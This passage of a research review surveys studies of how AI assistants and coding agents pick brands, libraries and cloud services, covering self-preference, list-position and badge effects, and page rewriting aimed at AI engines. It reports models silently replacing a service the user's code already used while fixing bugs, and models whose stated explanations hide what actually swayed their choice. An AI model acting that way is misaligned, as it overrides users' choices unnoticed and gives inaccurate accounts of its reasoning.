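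*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewording a shopping request changes the brands that GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommend when using web search. The study used about 20 requests, with about five variants of each, and collected roughly 6,000 answers. Some variants kept the meaning, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (customer relationship management software). Others added a constraint, such as a country or company size. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the sets of recommended brands, and the number of brands that two lists of five would share at that overlap.

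| Comparison | Jaccard overlap | Shared brands in two lists of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, repeated | 0.50 to 0.61 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Same prompt, OpenAI vs Anthropic | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Reworded, same meaning | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| Reworded, with an added constraint | 0.14 | 1.2 |

Changing "best" to "top" can alter the list about as much as changing the assistant. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. The low overlap when prompts added constraints is less worrying, because a small start-up may well need different software from a large firm. The figures for repeated prompts come from a separate set of 50 requests, so the choice of requests could explain part of the gap.

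A brand that tracks its visibility with one fixed prompt may therefore learn more about the prompt than about the assistant. This problem affects Monaco and colleagues' result less because they estimated one overall trend from 80 questions. The leading brand also seems more stable than the rest of the list, since rewording the prompt didn't change it in most of the categories Parikh tested.

### Popular brands and specialist picks

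Popularity bias is compatible with Parikh's finding that models name Nike but pick Brooks, partly because the studies measured different things. Monaco and colleagues counted every brand an answer mentioned, regardless of order, while Parikh also asked for a single pick. A model that lists Nike, Brooks, ASICS and Hoka and then picks Brooks adds to Nike's mentions but still chooses the specialist, as Parikh's models tended to do.

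A specialist brand can still be well known. Brooks is smaller than Nike but far better known than most of the 1,176 brands in the Italian audit. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* describes two groups of brands: prominent ones that assistants can easily reach, and the most obscure ones, which they can barely reach. A specialist in the first group can be recommended over the market leader while thousands of smaller firms never appear.

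Assistants recommend specialist products more often when the request is more specific. When Żatuchin asked for the best CRM for real estate agents, every answer included Follow Up Boss, a product for that trade, while HubSpot appeared in 40%. Malthouse and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect when their prompts described buyers' needs. Craftsman went from appearing in none of the drill lists to 35.4% of them, and L.L.Bean from none of the jacket lists to 5.4%. When the prompts borrowed language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models could evidently recommend both brands, but rarely did so in response to ordinary requests.

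Popularity seems to help a brand get onto the list, and a reputation for quality or for a particular use seems to help it become the final pick. Researchers could test this by repeating Parikh's two-turn question and comparing how strongly the list and the pick each depend on search interest.

### Are known brands safer recommendations?

Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. An adviser who can't test a product has good reason to treat a long record as evidence. A 4.5-star rating means less for an unknown company, whose reviews may be fake, than for one with years of sales. This argument is especially strong for insurance, where buyers may not learn for years whether a company pays its claims. Chu and Hou's results partly support the argument, since two of their three models usually dropped the known brand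 once another product had a slightly higher rating.

But safety cannot explain why Craftsman, Braun and Philips were missing from the lists, since they have long records too. What a model learned in training is also an imperfect guide to a company's record, because it leaves out newer companies, and a familiar one may have become worse since training ended. When two products are equally good, one buyer loses nothing by choosing the known brand, but if assistants steer every buyer that way, the newcomer never gets the sales and reviews it needs to build a record.

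None of these studies measured whether people who followed the advice were better off. A direct test would compare recommended brands with omitted ones at the same price, using return rates, complaints or laboratory results. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with invented names and add independent proof of quality to the page, such as a safety certificate. If the models mark down unknown brands because their quality is uncertain, the certificate should remove most of the penalty, whereas a penalty caused by the name alone should remain.

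## Which software tools coding agents choose

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit a project's files and run commands. When a developer tells an agent to "add a database" without naming one, the agent can select one, install it and write the code that depends on it. The developer may never see that there was a choice. The agent's selection becomes part of the software, and changing it later means undoing work.

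### What Claude Code picks

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), a study by the research firm Amplifying, tested Claude Code on four small starter projects: a web app built with the JavaScript framework Next.js, a browser app built with React, a Python data service and a command-line tool. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that named no tools, with five phrasings for each of 20 categories. Three Claude models each answered every prompt three times for each project it suited, and the researchers reset the files after each prompt. Other copies of Claude Code read the 2,430 responses and identified a main pick in 2,073. Some prompts asked for advice ("i need a database, what should i use") and others for work ("add user authentication"), and the study counts answers to both as picks.

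In some categories, coding agents chose the same tool almost every time. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, took 94% of the picks in its category. Stripe took 91% for payments, and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made buttons and menus, took 90% for interface components.

The most common choice across all categories was to write custom code instead of using an outside tool. Claude Code did so in 252 cases, or 12% of its picks, across 12 of the 20 categories. Custom code was the top choice in only three: real-time updates (21%), authentication (48%) and feature flags (69%), which switch features on for some users. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these cases and found that about 80% were clearly custom builds, so the true total is probably a little lower.

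Claude Code's picks depended heavily on the project. It always chose Vercel to host the two JavaScript web apps, but chose Railway in 82% of its hosting picks for Python. Some picks followed directly from the existing code, such as FastAPI for a project already built on it. The agent asked a clarifying question instead of making a clear pick in only 136 responses, about 6% of the total.

Defaults also changed between models. To connect the Next.js app to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used Prisma in 79% of its picks and the newer Drizzle in 21%, while Opus 4.6 used Drizzle every time. These figures are based on at most 15 answers per model. Ong and Vikati suggest that newer training data explains the shift, but a report the firm published in July 2026 lists the same training cutoff for both models, August 2025, so some other difference in training is a more likely cause.

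Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the prompts on Claude Fable 5. Custom code made up 21.4% of Fable's 761 picks, up from 11% for Sonnet 4.5. GitHub Actions and Stripe each rose to 100% of the picks in their categories. But shadcn/ui fell to 52% of its category, because Fable picked it every time in the Next.js app and picked a rival, Mantine, every time in the React app.

Custom code is sometimes a first step. In 53 of 163 custom builds, Fable named a product that could replace its code later. It left a note naming Redis with all 16 of the caches it wrote (temporary stores that speed up repeated requests). An agent's picks also partly reflect what it can set up without help. In one case, Fable wrote its own login system because the service Supabase needs an account and keys that only the user could create.

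Amplifying now sells services that help makers of developer tools measure and improve how agents use their products. This gives the firm a commercial reason to stress how much these defaults matter, but it doesn't make its counts (Amplifying, 2026) wrong.

### Differences between agents

In March 2026, Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* compared Codex and Claude Code on 60 prompts in 12 categories, using five projects. The two agents had the same top choice in seven categories, but in six of those it was custom code. The only named product that was the top choice for both was Grafana, for collecting logs.

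Two of the widest gaps between OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code involved products those companies had bought. For feature flags, Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of its answers, and Claude Code never did. For running JavaScript, Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of its answers, against 13% for Codex. The gaps were also wide for products that neither company owns, so these two may not reflect self-preference. Codex chose Cloudflare Workers in 49% of answers in that product's category and Claude Code in 9%, while for text messages and notifications Claude Code chose Twilio in 59% and Codex in 25%. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, after the training cutoff of the Claude model tested, so that model can't have learned of the purchase from its training data.

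In a later comparison, Amplifying asked coding agents which company's language model an app should use. Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers, while two Chinese agents, Kimi Code and ZCode, never named their own makers when asked in English. The Chinese models named Chinese companies much more often when asked in Chinese. Those companies' share of answers rose from about 1% in English to 32.5% in Chinese for Kimi K3, and from 3% to 49.3% for GLM-5.2.

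Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) covers a larger study by Armature, a company that also sells services to toolmakers. In 5,292 coding sessions, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all chose the same company's product in only 42% of cases. Differences in how often they searched the web may explain part of the disagreement, since Codex searched in 94% of sessions and Claude Code in about 30%. As with shopping lists, a mention often didn't lead to a choice. PayPal, for example, came up in 139 sessions and was never chosen.

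Neon took 66% of Armature's database picks and none of Fable's, apparently because Armature and Amplifying counted differently. Neon is a company that hosts the database software PostgreSQL. Amplifying counted PostgreSQL as the pick, while Armature seems to have counted the host, so the same app could count as PostgreSQL in one firm's figures and Neon in the other's.

### Libraries and programming languages

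Academic researchers had already studied such defaults in older models that wrote code without acting as agents. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks, three times each, and told them to use an outside library (ready-made code that a program can reuse). Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. The models often chose NumPy, a library for numerical work. For some models, up to 45% of the tasks where they used NumPy had a reference solution that didn't use it. A reference solution is only one correct way to do a task, so NumPy was not necessarily a bad choice.

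The models also favoured older libraries over newer ones with similar functions. They used pandas, from 2010, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, from 2020, even though Polars was gaining stars on the code-sharing site GitHub twice as fast. But in Amplifying's results, Opus 4.6 dropped Prisma for a newer rival, so models don't always prefer older tools.

Twist and colleagues tested which programming languages models use for five projects that suit Python poorly, such as a fast trading platform, and collected 100 answers per model for each. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. When the researchers asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, their recommendations seemed more suitable than the languages they had used, and the top recommendation matched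 the most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Auditing a model's advice can therefore miss what it does when it writes code.

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) analysed 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents made to 1,832 real projects, and found that the agents used 3,988 different outside libraries. They contrast this variety with the narrow preferences in earlier tests, but it may come more from the projects than from the agents, because an agent working on an established project will often use the libraries its developers have already chosen.

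About 1.3% of the pull requests added a new library to a project's list of requirements. That may be an undercount, because the researchers' program found additions in only 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, and projects in those languages tend to rely on many small packages. Agents' defaults probably matter most when a project is new, since much of the variety among added libraries came from a few pull requests that created whole projects.

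### Cloud services and unrequested replacements

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 with 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses of outside services, from speech recognition to cloud hosting. When the models wrote new code, the median Gini index across providers was 0.80, where 0 means equal use and 1 means maximum concentration. For speech recognition, more than 78% of the code used Google. Market share can't fully explain these choices. In cloud hosting, Amazon had 32% of the market and Microsoft Azure 23%, but Amazon appeared in over 30% of the models' code and Azure in only 2%.

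The study began after one researcher, in their own work, asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix code that used Dragonfly, a free tool for working with speech, but the model replaced Dragonfly with a paid Google service. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave models code that already used a particular service and asked for a change, such as fixing a bug. The models replaced the service in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9%.

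Most replacements occurred when models fixed bugs or translated code from Python to Java. Some translations may have needed a replacement, because a Python library doesn't always have a Java version. The replacement rate was only 0.3% when models added tests or new functions. In a test, 87% of participants failed to notice a replacement and accepted the code.

On a smaller set of prompts, many of which had already led to replacements, the models replaced the service named in the prompt in about 30% of responses. Explicitly telling them to keep the named service reduced this to 10%. Asking them to be fair and objective raised it to about 44%.

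### Do models favour their makers' services?

*The Invisible Hand* found that Gemini leaned toward Google, but so did several models from other companies. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built a test called VIBench to separate self-preference from a service's general popularity. It has 20 programming jobs, such as storing files or translating text, that several cloud companies' services can do. For each job, the researchers compared how often a model used its own maker's services with how often three control models did. The controls came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which sell none of the services in the test. The score is

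VIB = Σ_s w_s (p_model,s − p_control,s)

Here p is the share of answers to job s that used the maker's services, and w is that job's share of the model's answers. An answer that used two companies' services counted as half for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers and the controls used them in 28.2% of theirs, so its score is +18.8 percentage points.

The researchers collected 15,600 single answers and 2,000 agent runs, in each of which a model wrote a ten-file project. They counted OpenAI's services together with Microsoft's because the two companies are partners. They did not test any Anthropic models.

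| Model | Maker | Single answers | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
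| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |

In single answers, two models used their own makers' services less than the controls did, so self-preference isn't universal. The smaller positive scores are weak evidence of self-preference, because models differ even when no company tie is involved. Mistral's model, a control, used Google in 33.7% of its single answers, about 8 points more than the average of the other two controls, and that gap is as large as GPT-5.4 Mini's score. The evidence from agent runs is stronger, because all seven models scored above zero and the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro are far larger than any gap among the controls.

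The cause is unknown. A company may train its model on more examples of its own services without meaning to promote them, and Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent. Showing the models a list of alternatives didn't reliably lower their scores. In agent runs, it lowered Nova Pro's score from +51.0 to +10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +13.1 to +19.6.

The first choice often carried over to the rest of a project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of the services in four later files that did unrelated jobs. Much of this is the model's general preference, since it used Google in 71.4% of the main files. To isolate the effect of the first choice, the researchers would need to compare these projects with ones where the first file used another company. Staying with one provider can also be sensible, because the developer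 has fewer accounts and bills to manage.

### Benefits and costs of standard tools

A widely used tool has more documentation and more people who can maintain the code, and is more likely to work with other software. Agents may also write better code for it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) ran 135,495 coding tests and found that AI help is better for popular languages and frameworks. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of 51 frameworks for building AI agents, argues that this advantage is partly real, because more community resources make a framework easier for any developer to use. If an agent writes reliable code for a common tool and faulty code for a rare one, the common tool can be the right choice even when the rare one is technically better.

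A better new library can struggle to catch up, because it needs users before it has many examples, and agents may avoid it until those examples exist. The code that agents write today may also train later models. Better documentation may not solve the problem. In *ADK Arena*, the share of generated agents that properly used the framework stayed between 28% and 40% whatever information the coding model received. When agents favor the same service, a security flaw in it also affects many more products.

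Coding agents can still start choosing new tools, as they did with Drizzle. This also creates a risk for companies, which can lose most of their recommendations from one model to the next without any change in their products. Custom code avoids dependence on a supplier, but the developer then has to maintain it and fix its security flaws, which is a serious burden for a login system, though a small one for a cache.

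The harm from a poor default depends mostly on how hard it is to reverse. Fable wrote one of its caches so that Redis could replace it with little work. Moving a finished product to another cloud company can mean rewriting much of the code and transferring the data, so the agent should ask the user about that choice before it starts.

Developers can also set the defaults themselves by listing preferred tools in a file that the agent reads, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Toolmakers also write instructions for agents. Amplifying describes an example from the hosting company Vercel, a set of more than 40 React rules that developers can install with one command to steer Claude, Codex and Cursor.

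## Experiments on list position and labels

An audit can't show whether an assistant recommends the first product on a shop's page for its position or its merits, because shops usually list popular or relevant products first. An experiment can separate the two by shuffling the page at random. Over many shuffles, each product appears about equally often in every position, next to the same mix of rivals. If the assistant picks a product more often at the top than at the bottom, the position caused the difference. Badges also need to be assigned at random, because shops give "best seller" badges to products that already sell well.

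### A shop with shuffled products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to run such experiments on shopping agents. The agent receives a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. The products are real Amazon listings from eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The prompt contains no requirements, and the agent has to judge what would work well for a typical person, so every request leaves the choice open.

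The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In every version they shuffled the products and randomly changed each price, rating and review count. They also gave a "Sponsored" tag to between one and four products, an "Overall Pick" badge to one other product and a low-stock tag to another. They ran the main tests in August 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the newest models.

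Because so much changed at once, the researchers used a conditional logit model to separate the effects. It gives each product a score U, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses product j is then

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

where the sum covers all eight products. A coefficient is the amount that one feature adds to the score. For Claude Sonnet 4 the top row has a coefficient of 1.224, and exp(1.224) is about 3.4, so a place in the top row multiplies a product's odds by 3.4. Suppose the agent chooses a product 10% of the time when it is in the bottom row. Its odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. In the top row, with nothing else changed, the odds become 0.38, which is a probability of 0.38/1.38, or 27%.

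The table applies the published coefficients to a page of eight identical products. Without position bias, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
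| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but Claude preferred the middle columns, GPT-4.1 the left and Gemini the right. No single place on the page is best for every agent, which complicates selling a shop's top spot to advertisers.

Position doesn't fully explain the agents' choices. In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the original listings 1,000 times per category without changing prices or ratings. Claude chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness watch trials, while the other two models chose it in about 25%. The models never chose some products, such as the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers, although these appeared at the top as often as their rivals.

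The agents could also miss a better product. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the others in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the higher-rated one. Agents that failed tests of this kind sometimes explained their choice by dismissing the better price or rating as a display error.

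### Badges and sponsored tags

The three models were less likely to choose products with "Sponsored" tags and more likely to choose those with the "Overall Pick" badge. Low-stock tags had little effect or a negative one. Allouah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a plain text list of the products, without images, which is the format an agent might receive directly from a shop's computers. The table shows how each label changes the selection rate of a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

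| Model | Sponsored, screenshot | Sponsored, text list | Overall Pick, screenshot | Overall Pick, text list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 5.4% | 24.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 1.8% | 19.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 8.9% | 42.6% | 72.7% |

An advertisement can still improve the odds of being chosen, because it usually buys a better position in the list. For Claude, moving from the bottom row to the top multiplied the odds by 3.4, while the tag reduced them by only about 13%. For Gemini, the gain from the better row and the loss from the tag almost cancelled out.

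Position effects persisted in the text list, so they don't depend on how a model reads a picture. Claude's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times as high when it was listed first as when it was listed eighth. GPT-4.1 also favored the first position, while Gemini favored the third.

In the fitted model, a product with an "Overall Pick" badge could cost 65% to 138% more, depending on the AI model, and keep the same odds of being chosen. A place in the top row offset a price increase of 113% for Claude, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini.

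Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such values directly. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, to find the point where the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines on seven text models, with the older GPT-4o as the main one.

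At equal prices, six of the added sentences each won at least 95% of trials, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Studies that report only how often a label wins can therefore miss large differences in strength.

Even the largest of these premiums is far below the 65% to 138% calculated for the "Overall Pick" badge in ACES. A badge from the shop may influence the model more than a claim by the seller. Price probably also affects the choice more when two products are otherwise the same, because it is the only drawback.

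Buecheler and colleagues also point out that balancing the order of the options can hide a model's bias toward one position. A model that always chose the first product would pick each of the two products half the time and would look indifferent between them. Researchers therefore need to report choices by position as well as averages across positions.

### Instructions and updates

Telling an agent to ignore position left most of the effect in place. When Allouah and colleagues added that instruction in September 2025, the top-row coefficient fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini.

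Adding that the user was price sensitive had a much larger effect. The coefficients dropped to 0.60 for Claude and 0.62 for GPT-4.1, and Gemini's turned slightly negative, at −0.21. The "Overall Pick" badge lost nearly all its effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 and most of its effect on Gemini. A stated preference gives the agent a reason to choose one product over another, so position and badges affect the choice less.

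A model update can change these choices even when the shop stays the same. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row (coefficient −0.07), while the official version clearly favoured the top (0.59). The most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points. Gemini's top-row coefficient also rose from 0.34 in August to 0.66 in September with no change in the model's name. The other two models stayed about the same over those weeks.

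### Listings edited for the agent

Allouah and colleagues tested how much sellers would gain by adapting to an agent's preferences. They picked one product at random in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title. They gave the model a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent anything. They then compared the product's sales under the old and new titles over the same 200 shuffles.

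The new titles raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the gain came from a few cases. Three quarters of the category and model combinations showed no statistically significant change, while a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

A title change that sways one agent may have little effect on another. GPT-4.1 revised the title of an Aothia desk pad by adding "Large" and moving "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. The pad's share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, by 5.3 with Claude, and by 2.0 with Gemini, though the Gemini increase could be chance. Only one seller changed its title in each test, so the results don't show what would happen if all eight sellers did.

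### Newer models and human shoppers

The main patterns in ACES also appeared in later models. In a poster with the same title, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. Position effects differed between models, sponsored tags lowered a product's chances of being chosen, and endorsements from the shop raised them.

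Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, tested still newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash. They showed each model pictures of a shop display with twelve products, labelled A to L, on four shelves. In an ordinary list the first place also has the first label, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for first place. The text lists in ACES have this problem, since product number 1 was always at the top. To estimate the effects of letter, place and product separately, Kim and colleagues moved every product through all twelve places and assigned the letters in reading order, reverse order or random order.

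Labelling an option A multiplied its odds of being chosen by 2.3 to 8.8, compared with an average letter in the same position. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top multiplied its odds by 1.9 to 3.3, although the estimate for GPT-6 Luna is very uncertain. In an earlier study of people choosing from shelf photographs, the top shelf multiplied the odds by only about 1.1. People also tend to favour the centre of a display over its sides, but none of the three models clearly did. The human figures come from different products and displays, but the top-shelf gap is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

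Shelf height affects people partly by changing what they notice, but the models could find a named product or price about as well on the bottom shelf as on the top one. Their bias therefore arises when they choose. It had little effect when the prompt described a need that only one product met. The models then picked that product on 90% to 96% of shelves.

In a real shop, a high rank often reflects relevance or sales, so an agent that gives some weight to rank may choose better than one that ignores it. Random shuffling deliberately removes this link, so it can't show how much position bias harms shoppers in practice.

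ACES is also much simpler than real shopping. Its agent makes one choice from one screenshot, with no product pages or written reviews. An agent that opened several pages might rely less on the original order, but it might rely on it more if it opened only the top few results. The mock shop has no human buyers either, so it can't show how often people would accept the agent's choice.

### Causes of position bias

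The top-shelf preference seems to come from the order in which a model receives information. When Kim and colleagues turned the picture upside down, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash favoured the physically lowest shelf, because it was now at the top of the image. When each shelf came as a separate image in random order, the advantage moved to whichever shelf came first.

Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, trace the same tendency in text to architecture and training data. Many language models encode word order in a way that weakens the connection between distant parts of a text, and the first few tokens tend to attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. Training can strengthen the bias because models that rank search results often learn from lists in which the relevant passages are already near the top, so they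 can do well partly by relying on the order.

To measure the bias, the researchers put the relevant passage in each of 20 positions. Existing ranking models did worse when it came later in the list. They then trained a model on lists with the passages spread evenly over the positions, and gave more weight in training to rare movements up or down the list. That model performed almost equally well at all 20 positions. Training can therefore remove much of the bias without a new architecture, though the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes. The retrained model did slightly worse than the models it was compared with when the relevant passage was among the first three, where a good search engine would usually put it.

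Position bias can work against items near the start of a list. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, asked three small open models to rank 25 films or books for a user. They presented each list in 20 different orders and removed the randomness from the models' output, so any difference between the rankings came from the order. On average, 15% to 21% of item pairs switched order between two rankings of the same list. In the film test, Llama 3.2 3B was less likely to put a film in its top five if it came early in the list.

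An average for each position can hide this instability, because each position can get a fair share of recommendations overall while an individual user's list still depends heavily on the input order. One correction method that Bito and colleagues tested gave every position a more equal chance of reaching the top five, but its rankings varied with the input order far more than the uncorrected rankings did.

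### Authority signals in paper recommendations

Labels also affect which papers AI assistants recommend. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten papers to choose from. For each paper, the models received the title, abstract, citation count, and journal or conference, along with the authors' institutions and h-indices (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each).

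The researchers kept the titles, abstracts and order the same and changed the other details. In one version they swapped these details between prominent and obscure papers. In another they gave mid-ranked papers inflated citation counts, famous institutions and leading venues.

Swapping the details changed the recommended paper in 39.2% of cases, and boosting changed it in 21.7%. These rates overstate the effect of authority because the models ran at their default settings, which allow different answers to the same prompt. The study reports no comparison with repeated runs of the same prompt.

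The direction of the changes is better evidence. The most prominent papers' share of recommendations fell from 52.1% with their own details to 32.5% after the swap, while the lowest-ranked papers' share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Random variation alone would have left these shares about the same.

Inflated details had much less effect. Boosted papers received 27.1% of recommendations, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. These two models were also the least affected by the swap. GPT-5.4 changed its recommendation in 22.4% of cases, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 63.2%.

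A pilot with three small models compared the signals by attaching different details to ten copies of the same title and abstract. The publication venue had the most influence and the authors' institutions almost none. The prompt asked only which paper best addressed the question, though a respected venue can be evidence of quality because its reviewers have checked the paper.

A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether authority affected its choice. When Jinadu and colleagues told the models to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstract, the share of explanations that mentioned authority fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. Some of the remaining changes are ordinary variation, so the true gap between explanations and choices is probably smaller than it appears.

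A milder instruction to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts cut the mentions to 13.4% but barely affected the choices, which still changed in 41.9% of cases. The instruction did not cover the venue, which was the strongest signal in the pilot.

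## Experiments on rewriting pages to be chosen

Website owners can also try to change an assistant's choice by rewriting their pages. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often. It follows on from search engine optimization (SEO), which aims to move a page up a list of links. An AI system has to find a page and then use it in the answer, and an edit that helps with one step can hurt the other.

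Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, expresses the two steps as a product:

P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited | exposed)

A page is exposed if it is in the material that the model can draw on for its answer. Suppose a page is exposed for 20% of the questions on its topic, and the model cites it in half of those cases. The page is then cited in 10% of answers. If a rewrite raises the citation rate among exposed cases to 60% but lowers exposure to 15%, the page is cited in only 9% of answers. An assistant may also answer without searching. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, cites an audit in which ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs.

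### The first GEO study

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries, ranging from real Bing and Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college, and saved the text of Google's top five results for each. In the main test, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo all five pages for each of 1,000 queries and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, picked at random, and compared the new answers with the old ones.

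Their main measure of visibility counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives more weight to earlier sentences:

Visibility(c) = Σ_{s citing c} |s| · exp(−pos(s)/S) / Σ_{all s} |s|

Here |s| is the number of words in sentence s, pos(s) is its position in the answer, and S is the number of sentences in the answer. In an answer with five sentences of equal length, the first counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. The researchers scaled the scores so that the five pages' scores always add up to 100.

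| Edit | Visibility score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Use a more authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Repeat keywords from the query | 17.7 | −8% |

The study's best-known claim, a gain of "up to 40%", comes from the result for quotations. The gain is in the share of an answer devoted to a page that the model was certain to receive, though Martinez notes that people often present it as a promise of ranking high in ChatGPT. In a test on Perplexity, the model was also certain to receive the pages, because the researchers uploaded them as files. Quotations raised the score there from 24.1 to 29.1.

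The edits also didn't have to be true. One of the study's examples adds "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots and jobs, with no source for the number.

### Smaller gains in later tests

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar edits on more than 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. It measured how far the edits moved a page up the order in which the answer cited its sources. Only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, all for products, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

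The most effective edit, putting a summary written for language models at the top of the page, moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average. Placing the unedited page first in the material given to the model moved it up by 2.77 places. Adding statistics, the second-best edit in the first study, moved pages down by 0.53 places for web questions and 0.80 for debates.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure, since a model can write at length about a source that it cites third. That can't be the whole explanation, because quotations still raised the result from 19.3 to 27.3 when Aggarwal and colleagues scored position without word count. The studies also used different models, pages and tasks, and a newer model may respond less to a quotation or a number. The weak results fit those of Monaco and colleagues, who found that rewriting a page without changing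 its facts had almost no effect. However, new product titles gained a few percentage points in the mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues.

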